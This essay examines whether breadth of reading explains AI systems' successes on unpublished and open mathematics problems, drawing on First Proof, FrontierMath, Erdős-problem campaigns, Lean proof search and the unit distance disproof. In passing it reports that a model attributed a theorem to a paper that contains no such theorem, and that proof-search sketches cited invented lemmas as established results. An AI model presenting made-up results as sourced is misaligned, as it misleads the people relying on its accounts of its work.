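Breadth of reading can't explain much of the success on Problems 6 and 7. The definition in Problem 7 was new, but all four systems found a counterexample. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, and they said their argument was very different from the closest paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for about $11. Its proof followed the same general strategy as the mathematicians' proof, but a referee noted that it had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

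Solving Problem 2 depended mostly on knowing a single paper by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who did not might need years. All three successful systems adapted that proof. But it had appeared the year before in one of the best-known journals and concerned nearly the same question, so using it did not require the kind of distant connection that broad reading is supposed to make possible.

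Problem 5 comes closer. It asked whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one long-run statistical state. Its contributors said they had needed "the right mix of people", because some had the idea for the overall proof and others could make the estimates. ProofCouncil combined a recent tool for such estimates, the stochastic sewing lemma, with a classical argument about long-run behaviour. The referees judged the proof correct and novel, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding result in the human proof.

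ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main model, failed on the same problem when it worked alone. It cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", and so skipped the main difficulty. The two systems had largely the same knowledge in their weights. What ProofCouncil added was mostly more computing and more checking, at a cost of $313 instead of $11. (It also made some use of other companies' models, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

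*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later harness, Ansatz, which keeps a growing record of accepted lemmas and failed approaches for its models to build on. On the same ten problems, it produced nine proofs that its checking model accepted, including one for Problem 4, which none of the four official systems had solved. But experts didn't grade these proofs, and a model's check is weaker evidence than a referee's.

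### The connection that every system missed

Problem 3 tested the argument from breadth most directly. Shareholders own fractions $w_1,\dots,w_m$ of a company, adding up to 1, and each attends a meeting independently with probability $p$. The problem was to find every $p$ for which the attendees together own at least a fraction $p$ of the shares with probability at least $p$, however the shares are divided.

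Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had noticed a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. It states that if $n\ge 4k$, any $n$ real numbers whose sum isn't negative include at least $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ groups of $k$ whose sum isn't negative either. For $p=k/n$, the link works like this:

1. Send each shareholder to one of $n$ rooms at random, then open $k$ of the rooms at random. Each shareholder gets out with probability $k/n=p$, independently of the others, just as in the original problem.
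2. Subtract $1/n$ from the total fraction of shares in each room. The resulting $n$ numbers add up to zero. The people in the open rooms own at least $k/n$ of the shares exactly when the numbers for those rooms have a sum of at least zero.
3. According to the conjecture, this happens for at least $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the rooms. As a share of all the choices, that is exactly $k/n=p$.

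Mathematicians have proved only part of the conjecture. They have shown that the inequality holds for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$.

Milojević and Sudakov wrote that the solution needs "wide-area knowledge to spot the connection". None of the four systems made it. ProofCouncil derived a condition that, after trivial rescaling, is a case of the conjecture, but didn't identify it as one. ProofCouncil still passed because the rest of its answer was correct and partly new. It showed that the inequality can fail for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for $p=1/k$ and, when $k\ge6$, for $p=2/k$.

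The conjecture is old and has been seriously attempted repeatedly, so it must appear in many papers. The systems probably had it in their weights and could have looked it up, but nothing prompted them to think of it. This looks like a failure of recall (premise 3 of the argument). It also fits the laboratory finding that models recall a theorem more easily when something in their context names it. However, this is only one problem, and the models date from spring 2026.

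The selection process again removed some problems where breadth of reading helped. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. So in at least two cases, models found relevant literature that the contributors seem to have missed, but the scores include neither case.

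Citations were poor throughout. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its claimed proof of Problem 4 on a theorem equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees also found that solutions explained routine steps in detail and hurried over the hard ones. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suggests that this is because routine steps appear many times in training text and new ones don't. That is plausible, but a model that can't prove the hard steps would produce the same pattern.

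### The third round

In October 2026 ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. First Proof (2026) reported that each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Referees thought that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

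A fifth system, built on the open model Kimi K3, solved none, even though running it cost about $2,000. Kimi K3 was presumably trained on much of the same mathematics as the other models. If so, training on a broad literature is not enough. But their training data may be very different, and the models also differ in size and in how their makers trained them to reason.

### FrontierMath and the 2011 preprint

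FrontierMath is a larger set of unpublished problems, run by the research group Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. Experts write problems that would take specialists hours or days, each with a number or formula as its answer so that a computer can grade it. The problems come in four tiers, with the hardest in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published a few samples and keeps the rest private. However, OpenAI has access to all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, with solutions to all 28.

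The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives results for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives that model's scores separately for the problems that OpenAI could and couldn't see.

| Model | All 48 problems | 28 that OpenAI could see | 20 that it couldn't |
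|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 25% | 55% |

OpenAI's models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on those it couldn't, whereas they should have done better if its access had inflated the scores. Epoch AI notes, however, that GPT-5.4 Pro's difference isn't statistically significant.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which left 41. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The same month it solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI announced in henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. (On 68 open Erdős problems it scored only 3%, as Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report.)

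Published work can offer a shortcut to an unpublished answer. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions include one to a problem that no model had solved before. According to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

This didn't break the rules. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems aren't public and looking up papers is part of research. But the problem's author meant it to require a long argument, and part of that argument had already been published. Keeping a solution secret doesn't guarantee that nobody has published a shortcut. Shortcuts are also easier to use on FrontierMath than on First Proof, because a model needs only the right final answer and doesn't have to prove that the shortcut applies.

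Like Kolda's question, the case is good evidence that models find useful results that specialists don't know. We can't tell from either case how common this is. Epoch AI describes nothing similar for GPT-5.4 Pro's other 17 solutions, but a shortcut is hard to notice if the model doesn't cite it.

### Bubeck's step-size experiment

In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper and asked it to improve the main theorem. He had chosen a paper that was too recent to be in GPT-5's training data and whose second version improved on the first.

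The paper is about gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function $f$ by repeatedly stepping downhill:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\,\nabla f(x_k).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $f$ is convex (bowl-shaped), and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $f$ can change. The question is which step sizes guarantee that each drop, $D_k=f(x_k)-f(x_{k+1})$, is at least as large as the next. The first version proved this for $\eta$ up to $1/L$ and showed that it can fail above $1.75/L$. GPT-5 Pro took about 17 minutes to prove it up to $1.5/L$. In the second version, the human authors had reached $1.75/L$, the best possible value.

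GPT-5 Pro's proof is short. Write $g_k$ for the gradient $\nabla f(x_k)$ and $\Delta$ for $g_{k+1}-g_k$. Two standard facts about convex functions give

$$D_k\ge \eta\langle g_{k+1},g_k\rangle+\frac{|\Delta|^2}{2L},\qquad D_{k+1}\le\eta\,|g_{k+1}|^2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$D_k-D_{k+1}\ge-\eta\langle g_k,\Delta\rangle+\left(\frac1{2L}-\eta\right)|\Delta|^2.$$

A third standard fact is that $-\eta\langle g_k,\Delta\rangle$ is at least $|\Delta|^2/L$, so

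$$D_k-D_{k+1}\ge\left(\frac{3}{2L}-\eta\right)|\Delta|^2,$$

which can't be negative if $\eta\le1.5/L$.

Bubeck checked the model's reasoning and found no web search. The proof also differs from the one in the second version, which weights several inequalities so that certain terms cancel. Contamination therefore looks unlikely. But the proof doesn't require broad knowledge of the literature, since all three facts are basic tools of the field and the first version showed the model what kind of argument to make. Bubeck thought some experts could have found the improvement in hours and most in a few days.

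The test used a single paper, chosen by Bubeck, who worked for the company that made the model, although he says it was the first one he tried. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, later derived $1.75/L$ without seeing the paper's first version. It describes no check that those models hadn't already been exposed to the published answer. If they hadn't, longer reasoning closed the remaining gap without help from the paper.

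A physics example in the same report shows that solving an easier problem first can change a model's answer. Asked for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, GPT-5 Pro wrongly answered that there were none of interest. After solving the simpler version without a black hole, it found the right ones, which matched a recent paper it had no access to. The physicist Alex Lupsasca suggests that the easier problem may have primed the model's recall, but the model may equally have found a method there that it could adapt.

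### Varying access to the literature

All these tests withhold the answer but leave the rest of the literature available to the models. To measure what breadth contributes, researchers would also have to vary the literature available.

The simplest way to test the effect of web search is to run the same model with and without it. First Proof did this informally before releasing its first ten questions, using one prompt that allowed search and another that told the model to reason through the answer without searching. The runs without search were sometimes better, producing the best answer to Question 9 and the only attempt at the general case of Question 4, although that attempt failed. On Question 7, the same false lemma appeared with and without search, so it probably didn't come from a web page.

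Abouzaid and colleagues describe the best answers but don't give a success rate for each prompt, and there were too few runs to measure the effect of search. Comparing answers with and without search also can't settle whether the model used the literature, because without search it can still draw on papers it learned in training. Question 9, for example, extends a theorem from a 2024 paper that the model may have learned this way.

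Researchers could also limit training by date. RealMath, a benchmark that First Proof's organisers describe, takes its questions from papers posted after the tested models' training cutoff. That reduces contamination but doesn't vary breadth, because the models still have all their training data from before the cutoff. It would be better to train otherwise identical models on text up to different dates and give them the same research problems. If the model trained on more recent papers did better, the cause could be a particular theorem in those papers or more practice with proofs in general.

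The most direct test would be to train a model without one field, such as probability theory, and see whether it could still solve geometry problems whose known proofs borrow from that field. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for trivia when they deleted documents and retrained a model. No published experiment on research mathematics seems to withhold a field from training or compare models trained up to different dates. A field would also be hard to remove completely, because geometry papers quote and explain theorems from probability. If the model failed, it could be because it lacked a particular fact or because it had never learned to reason about chance.

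## Success rates when models work through whole lists of open problems

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten successes came from twelve attempts or ten thousand. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained about such reports in general that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom).

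A few groups have worked through long lists of open problems and reported how many they tried. The failures matter to the argument that models benefit from breadth, because a model has the same knowledge whichever problem it tries. If it solves some problems and not others, the difference must come from the problems or from luck.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on their 700 problems between 2 and 9 December 2025. They didn't have enough experts to read 700 answers, so they filtered them in stages:

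1. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct.
2. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem at hand, quickly cut these to 27.
3. Specialists studied the 27 closely, and consulted outsiders when an answer was correct but might not be new.

The team could mark 200 of the 212 answers conclusively as right or wrong. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site uses, so it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. Sometimes the problem statement itself was faulty. The site had copied Problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but after Aletheia solved this non-trivial version, experts realised that Erdős had misstated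 the problem in the paper.

That left 13 useful answers, 6% of those the verifier had passed. Mathematicians didn't always agree on what counted as correct. In one answer to Problem 1051, Aletheia justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". Four mathematicians accepted this, a fifth did not, and they never settled the disagreement.

The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, classes four of the 13 as apparently new and nine as already in the literature. The first version had five and eight, and Jiang and colleagues still give those figures. By the latest count, Aletheia found apparently new solutions to 0.6% of the problems, and two of the four settled only part of a question.

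The team's experts thought that none of the four solutions was worth a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The best solution, to Problem 1051, doesn't seem to follow any earlier human argument directly, but it uses the classical method of dropping the beginning of a series and applying a known test to the rest. People working with Aletheia later generalised it in a research paper.

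Feng and colleagues concluded that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. With the possible exception of Problem 1051, the right expert could easily have solved any of them, but experts have little time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the early successes on Erdős problems similarly: some solutions were already in print, and the other problems were minor questions solved with known methods.

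This explanation fits the 13 problems that Aletheia answered, but it doesn't explain why Aletheia failed on the other 687, many of which are also obscure. Obscurity may be why an easy problem was still open, but the problem also had to be easy enough for Aletheia to solve.

### Proof search in Lean

Experts have less to read if the model has to write its proofs in Lean, because Lean rejects the flawed ones. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe a Google DeepMind system of this kind, AlphaProof Nexus. They ran it on 353 statements from Bloom's collection, which were all those that a public repository then held in Lean form. The system works like this:

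1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a sketch of a proof, with placeholders for the parts it can't yet prove.
2. Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the sketch.
3. AlphaProof, a separate system trained on olympiad-level problems in Lean, tries to fill the placeholders.
4. A cheaper model ranks the sketches, and the better ones become starting points for new attempts.

The search ends when a sketch has no placeholders left, or after 3,000 rounds. AlphaProof Nexus proved or disproved nine of the 353 statements (2.5%), at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. Some of the nine are parts or variants of the same problem, so Adamczewski and Bloom count them as seven Erdős problems, four of which the system unambiguously resolved.

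The cost per solved problem also excludes unsuccessful searches. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would be about $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure may be higher, since unsuccessful searches ran until they reached the limit.

The solution to Problem 125 shows what these proofs are like. Let $A$ be the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and $B$ the set of those that do so in base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether sums of a member of $A$ and a member of $B$ make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to $N$ once $N$ is large. Counting doesn't rule this out, because up to $N$ there are roughly $N^{0.63}$ members of $A$ and $N^{0.5}$ members of $B$, which makes about $N^{1.13}$ pairs, more than enough to reach every number.

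The system's proof relies on places where a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4. If $3^m$ and $4^k$ are both close to some number $S$, then the members of $A$ below $3^m$ are at most

$$1+3+\dots+3^{m-1}<\tfrac12\,3^m,$$

or about $S/2$, and in the same way the members of $B$ below $4^k$ are at most about $S/3$. Their sums therefore stop at about $5S/6$. Any other sum uses a number of size at least about $S$, so almost nothing between $5S/6$ and $S$ is a sum. Applying this idea at many scales thins out the sums until, for suitable $N$, they make up as small a share of the numbers up to $N$ as one likes. The answer is therefore no.

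The proof is clever but uses only ideas from number theory. The other solutions mostly use standard tools from number theory or combinatorics, such as the Chinese remainder theorem and sets with no three evenly spaced members. This kind of recombination doesn't require reading outside the field.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a basic agent, in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately with only Lean's error messages as help. The basic agent solved all nine statements that the full system had solved, but they didn't run it on the rest, so we don't know how many of the 353 it would have solved by itself. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the hardest statements, but less on most of the others. When they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models, the basic agent solved none. Smaller models know less and reason less well, and this test doesn't show which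 of the two mattered.

The failures are more informative about how well the system recalls the literature. In several of the best unsuccessful sketches, the system left a lemma unproved, claiming it was an established result from the literature. People checked and found that the system had made these results up.

### The same 492 conjectures, with newer models and a library

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database whose contributors record conjectures along with the sequences. Gemini selected the conjectures and was told to avoid famous problems and favour those suited to automated proof. AlphaProof Nexus proved or disproved 44 of them (9%).

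Soon afterwards, Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same conjectures to general-purpose models with a few simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%, on a budget of $50 per conjecture. That model came out about three months after the one used in AlphaProof Nexus. Outsiders can't compare the two models' training data, but the mathematical literature grew very little in three months. The improvement more likely came from better reasoning, or more skill in writing Lean, than from wider reading.

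Adamczewski also gave some models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from arXiv, and compared their results with and without it on 100 of the conjectures, chosen at random. The library made no difference. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points.

This is one of the few direct tests of access to the literature, but it has limits. As in First Proof's runs without web search, the models could already draw on papers from their training. The papers stop in 2022. For 47% of all 492 conjectures, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no references or links, so there may have been nothing relevant to find. The test does show that being unable to look things up was not why models failed on problems like these.

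Some of the solutions needed computation more than knowledge of the literature. The number theorist Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that, for every $n$, every possible remainder on division by $n$ appears among the numbers $2^k-k$ before $k$ reaches a certain bound. A model disproved this with $n=550{,}172$, for which one remainder doesn't appear until $k$ has passed 17 million.

### OpenAI's October release

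On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model got results on about 9%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) lists geometry, computer science and algebra among the fields.

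Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 230 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which they estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, because a sign error in one undermined a construction that the other two also used, and had repaired 14 more. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. These numbers are small for 722 manuscripts, but readers had had little time to look for errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited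 Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI checker that found significant mistakes in each of 11 research papers. OpenAI's internal models had missed all of these mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions survived correction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

Obscurity is a less plausible explanation for the October results than for Aletheia's, because they include solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in one AI-generated ranking. Such a ranking is crude, but it should at least reflect how well known a problem is. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so most did not come from searching through cases for a counterexample.

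It is harder to tell where the ideas came from, because OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the rest, readers have to infer the ideas' origin from the finished proof.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table puts the campaigns side by side, together with FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

| Campaign | Problems tried | What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
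|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems | apparently new answer to all or part | 4 | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements | Lean proof or disproof | 9 | 2.5% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures | Lean proof or disproof | 44 | 9% |
| Adamczewski, Claude Opus 4.8 | the same 492 | Lean proof or disproof for up to $50 | 147 | 30% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 in many fields | full or partial result | 372 | 9% |
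| OpenAI's October release | the same 4,000 | full solution | about 230 | 6% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 major Erdős problems | Lean proof or disproof for up to $300 | 2 | 3% |

AlphaProof Nexus in May and OpenAI's model in October both had a success rate of 9%, but this doesn't show that they were about equally good, because their problems and counting rules differed. Gemini had picked the OEIS conjectures partly because they suited automated proof, while OpenAI's list included some of the best-known problems in mathematics. OpenAI also counted special cases as results, whereas a Lean campaign counts a special case only if someone has entered it on the list as a separate statement.

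The lists also change over time. By September 2026 many of the easier Erdős problems had been solved, so a campaign that started then faced a harder list than Aletheia had. A better model could therefore have a lower success rate than an older one. In the table, only the two rates for the 492 OEIS conjectures are reasonably comparable, and even those came from different agents with different budgets.

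### What the solved problems have in common

Bloom's view of the Erdős problems that AI had solved by August 2026 is close to that of Feng and colleagues. He says many were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But he makes an exception for Problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five problems of that calibre.

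FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to identify such problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 65 of the 652 problems then open. He included only conjectures for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI had also tested three of those four models on OEIS conjectures. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, the best two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled 44% and 43% of the random 100. On Bloom's problems, both scored zero, despite having more money and the library of arXiv papers. A model's knowledge is the same in both tests, so the choice of problems alone can move its score from zero to over 40%. That fits the view that neglected problems are the easiest to solve. But neglect alone doesn't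 put a problem within these models' reach, since both failed on more than half of the OEIS conjectures, most of which have probably received little attention.

In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the 68 problems. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing altogether. One of them disproved Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 up to $2^{n-1}$ have this property, but so do some sets with a slightly smaller maximum, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7 in place of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be smaller than any such fraction. The model used linear algebra to build matrices with ever smaller determinants, then turned the matrices into sets of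 numbers.

This connects two subjects, but every mathematician learns linear algebra as a student. Many people who tried Problem 1 must have known enough to understand the method, so the difficulty for them was thinking of it. The disproof of Problem 74 is even more elementary. It concerns infinite networks that are very close to being two-colourable, and it repeatedly removes a few lines to break short odd cycles until three colours are enough.

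GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, using what appear on first examination to be three distinct arguments. It also found three distinct arguments for Problem 126 in four attempts. If a problem's only solution depended on one obscure theorem, we would expect every successful attempt to use it. The variety of arguments suggests that the model was reasoning well with common tools. However, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that mathematicians haven't yet fully understood any of the five proofs.

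Links between fields are rarer in this evidence, but the Lean campaigns are biased against them. A proof on paper can cite a deep theorem from another field in one line, but in Lean the model must prove any theorem it uses that isn't in the library. OpenAI's solution of Problem 90, the unit distance problem, took 18 pages on paper and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep result that the library lacked. A model with a budget of a few hundred dollars could not have completed the Lean proof. Tests in Lean therefore favour self-contained arguments and probably understate what models can do with the wider literature.

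The October release accepted ordinary proofs, so it should contain more such links. Leech and colleagues assess the originality of its major results separately from their importance, and the two can differ greatly. They call the result on the Riemann zeta function unprecedented in significance, but quote the opinion that its originality is "nothing much". The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This is a sophisticated recombination, but it is again within number theory.

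### Trying everything and knowing everything

A model can benefit from two kinds of breadth, which are easy to confuse. One is knowing results from many fields, which helps when a proof needs a result that specialists don't know. The other is trying a great many problems, which produces successes even if every proof uses only standard methods.

If a solver tries $N$ problems and has probability $p_i$ of solving the $i$th, the expected number of successes is

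$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_N.$$

A mathematician who works on five problems over several years, with a 20% chance of solving each, would be expected to solve one. A model with only a 1% chance on each of 4,000 problems would be expected to solve 40. The model would look far more productive, although it was twenty times less likely to solve any given problem. Broader knowledge increases the chance of solving each problem, whereas attempting more problems increases the expected total without changing that chance.

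Much of the success on neglected problems seems to come from trying many of them. Mathematicians have limited time, and few would spend a month on a forgotten question from 1980 that probably leads nowhere, but a model can try it for a few hundred dollars. Feng and colleagues similarly say that AI may speed up the parts of mathematics where expert attention is the bottleneck.

The two kinds of breadth overlap, because attempting problems from every field requires knowing something about each one. Few people could even understand the statements of 4,000 open problems from many fields, let alone know the usual methods for each. A neglected problem that can be solved with a known technique is also, in a modest sense, an unused connection, since the question and the technique were both in print and nobody had put them together. So these results support premise 1 of the argument from breadth.

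But sixty-three models, each trained well in one main area of mathematics, could divide up the list and solve the same problems, as long as each proof stayed within a single area. The argument from breadth therefore depends on problems that one broad model would solve and none of those specialists would. To find out how common such problems are, someone would have to record which fields each proof draws on, which is possible only once a proof exists.

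## The unit distance problem: a case in which two fields were joined

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, Problem 90 in Bloom's collection. The problem comes from geometry and most of the proof from algebraic number theory, so this is the kind of success we would expect if the argument from breadth is right. The case is also unusually well documented, because nine mathematicians simplified the proof, traced its ingredients to earlier papers and commented individually on how the model had succeeded where people hadn't, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

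The unit distance problem was well known, so obscurity can't explain this success as it does many of the earlier ones. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem. A month before the announcement, Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems are trivial.

### Erdős's grid

The problem is to place $n$ points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and counting neighbours this way counts each pair twice.

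Shrinking the grid gives more, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are 1 apart whenever they are five grid steps apart, and five steps can run diagonally because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Each point then has 12 neighbours (if it isn't too close to the edge). With spacing $1/\sqrt{65}$ it has 16, because

$$65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2,$$

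and each of these sums gives eight points on the circle, once we allow for signs and order. With spacing $1/\sqrt{1105}$ it has 32, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways.

These numbers come from the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. Some primes split into two factors there, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. To find a point on the circle for 65, choose one factor of 5 and one factor of 13 and multiply them:

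$$(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i,\qquad (2+i)(3-2i)=8-i.$$

There are two choices for each prime, and we can rotate the result by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which makes $2\times2\times4=16$ points. In general, a product of $t$ different primes that each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 gives $4\cdot2^t$ points. For example, $1105=5\cdot13\cdot17$ gives 32 points.

But larger products need larger grids, or most of the neighbours will lie outside. Each further prime only doubles the number of neighbours, while it multiplies the necessary number of points by an ever larger factor. The best Erdős could get from the grid was about

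$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for a constant $c$. As $n$ grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does substantially better, and later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, from 1984, is of order $n^{4/3}$.

OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed $\delta>0$ there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance 1.

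### From the grid to towers of number fields

Dividing a Gaussian integer by its mirror image always gives a number of absolute value 1. For example,

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i}=\frac{3+4i}{5}.$$

Adding a complex number of absolute value 1 to any point in the plane moves the point by exactly 1. The grid with spacing 1/5 contains 12 such numbers, so each of its points has 12 neighbours at distance 1. A construction that beats Erdős's needs many more such numbers with a common denominator, without using too many points.

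The new proof gets them from larger number fields. A number field is a system of numbers made by adding a root of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to describe each element. Adding $\sqrt2$ gives a field of degree 2, with elements $a+b\sqrt2$. Each element has conjugates, which come from replacing the root with the polynomial's other roots. The other conjugate of $a+b\sqrt2$ is $a-b\sqrt2$.

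The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

1. **Replace the Gaussian integers.** Take a number field $L$ of degree $f$ in which all conjugates are real, and add $i$ to get a field $K$. If $L$ is just the fractions, this gives Erdős's case. In any such $K$, an element with absolute value 1 keeps that absolute value in all its conjugates.
2. **Get many choices from one prime.** In the Gaussian integers, 101 splits into one pair of factors. In a suitable $K$ it splits into $f$ pairs. If we take $k$ factors from each pair, with repeats allowed, there are $k+1$ ways to do so for each pair and $(k+1)^f$ combinations in all.
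3. **Turn the combinations into numbers.** The factors in $K$ are generally ideals, which behave like numbers under multiplication but may not correspond to any actual number. Ideals fall into $h$ classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number $\alpha$. By the pigeonhole principle, at least $(k+1)^f/h$ combinations share a class. Comparing each with a fixed one gives an $\alpha$, and dividing $\alpha$ by its complex conjugate gives a different number of absolute value 1 each time.
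4. **Keep the number of classes down.** The discriminant of $K$ is a whole number that measures the field's size and bounds $h$. Its root discriminant is the $2f$-th root of this (ignoring the sign), since $K$ has degree $2f$. If the root discriminant is at most $r$, then $h\le r^{2f}$, so there are at least $\left((k+1)/r^2\right)^f$ numbers of absolute value 1. If $r$ stays fixed while $f$ grows, a large enough $k$ makes this number grow exponentially.
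5. **Make a grid in many dimensions and project it.** Plot each element of $K$ with a fixed common denominator as a point with $f$ complex coordinates, taken from its conjugates. These points form a regular lattice. Keep those whose coordinates all lie in discs of a fixed radius, placed so as to catch many pairs that differ by one of the special numbers. Then discard every coordinate but the first, which leaves points in the plane. No two points merge, because a nonzero number can't have a conjugate equal to zero, and every such pair is exactly 1 apart.

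The improvement comes from comparing two exponentials. For some constants $a>1$ and $b>1$, each point has on average at least $a^f$ neighbours, while the number of points $n$ is at most $b^f$. So the average number of neighbours is at least

$$a^f=(b^f)^{\log a/\log b}\ge n^{\log a/\log b},$$

a fixed positive power of $n$.

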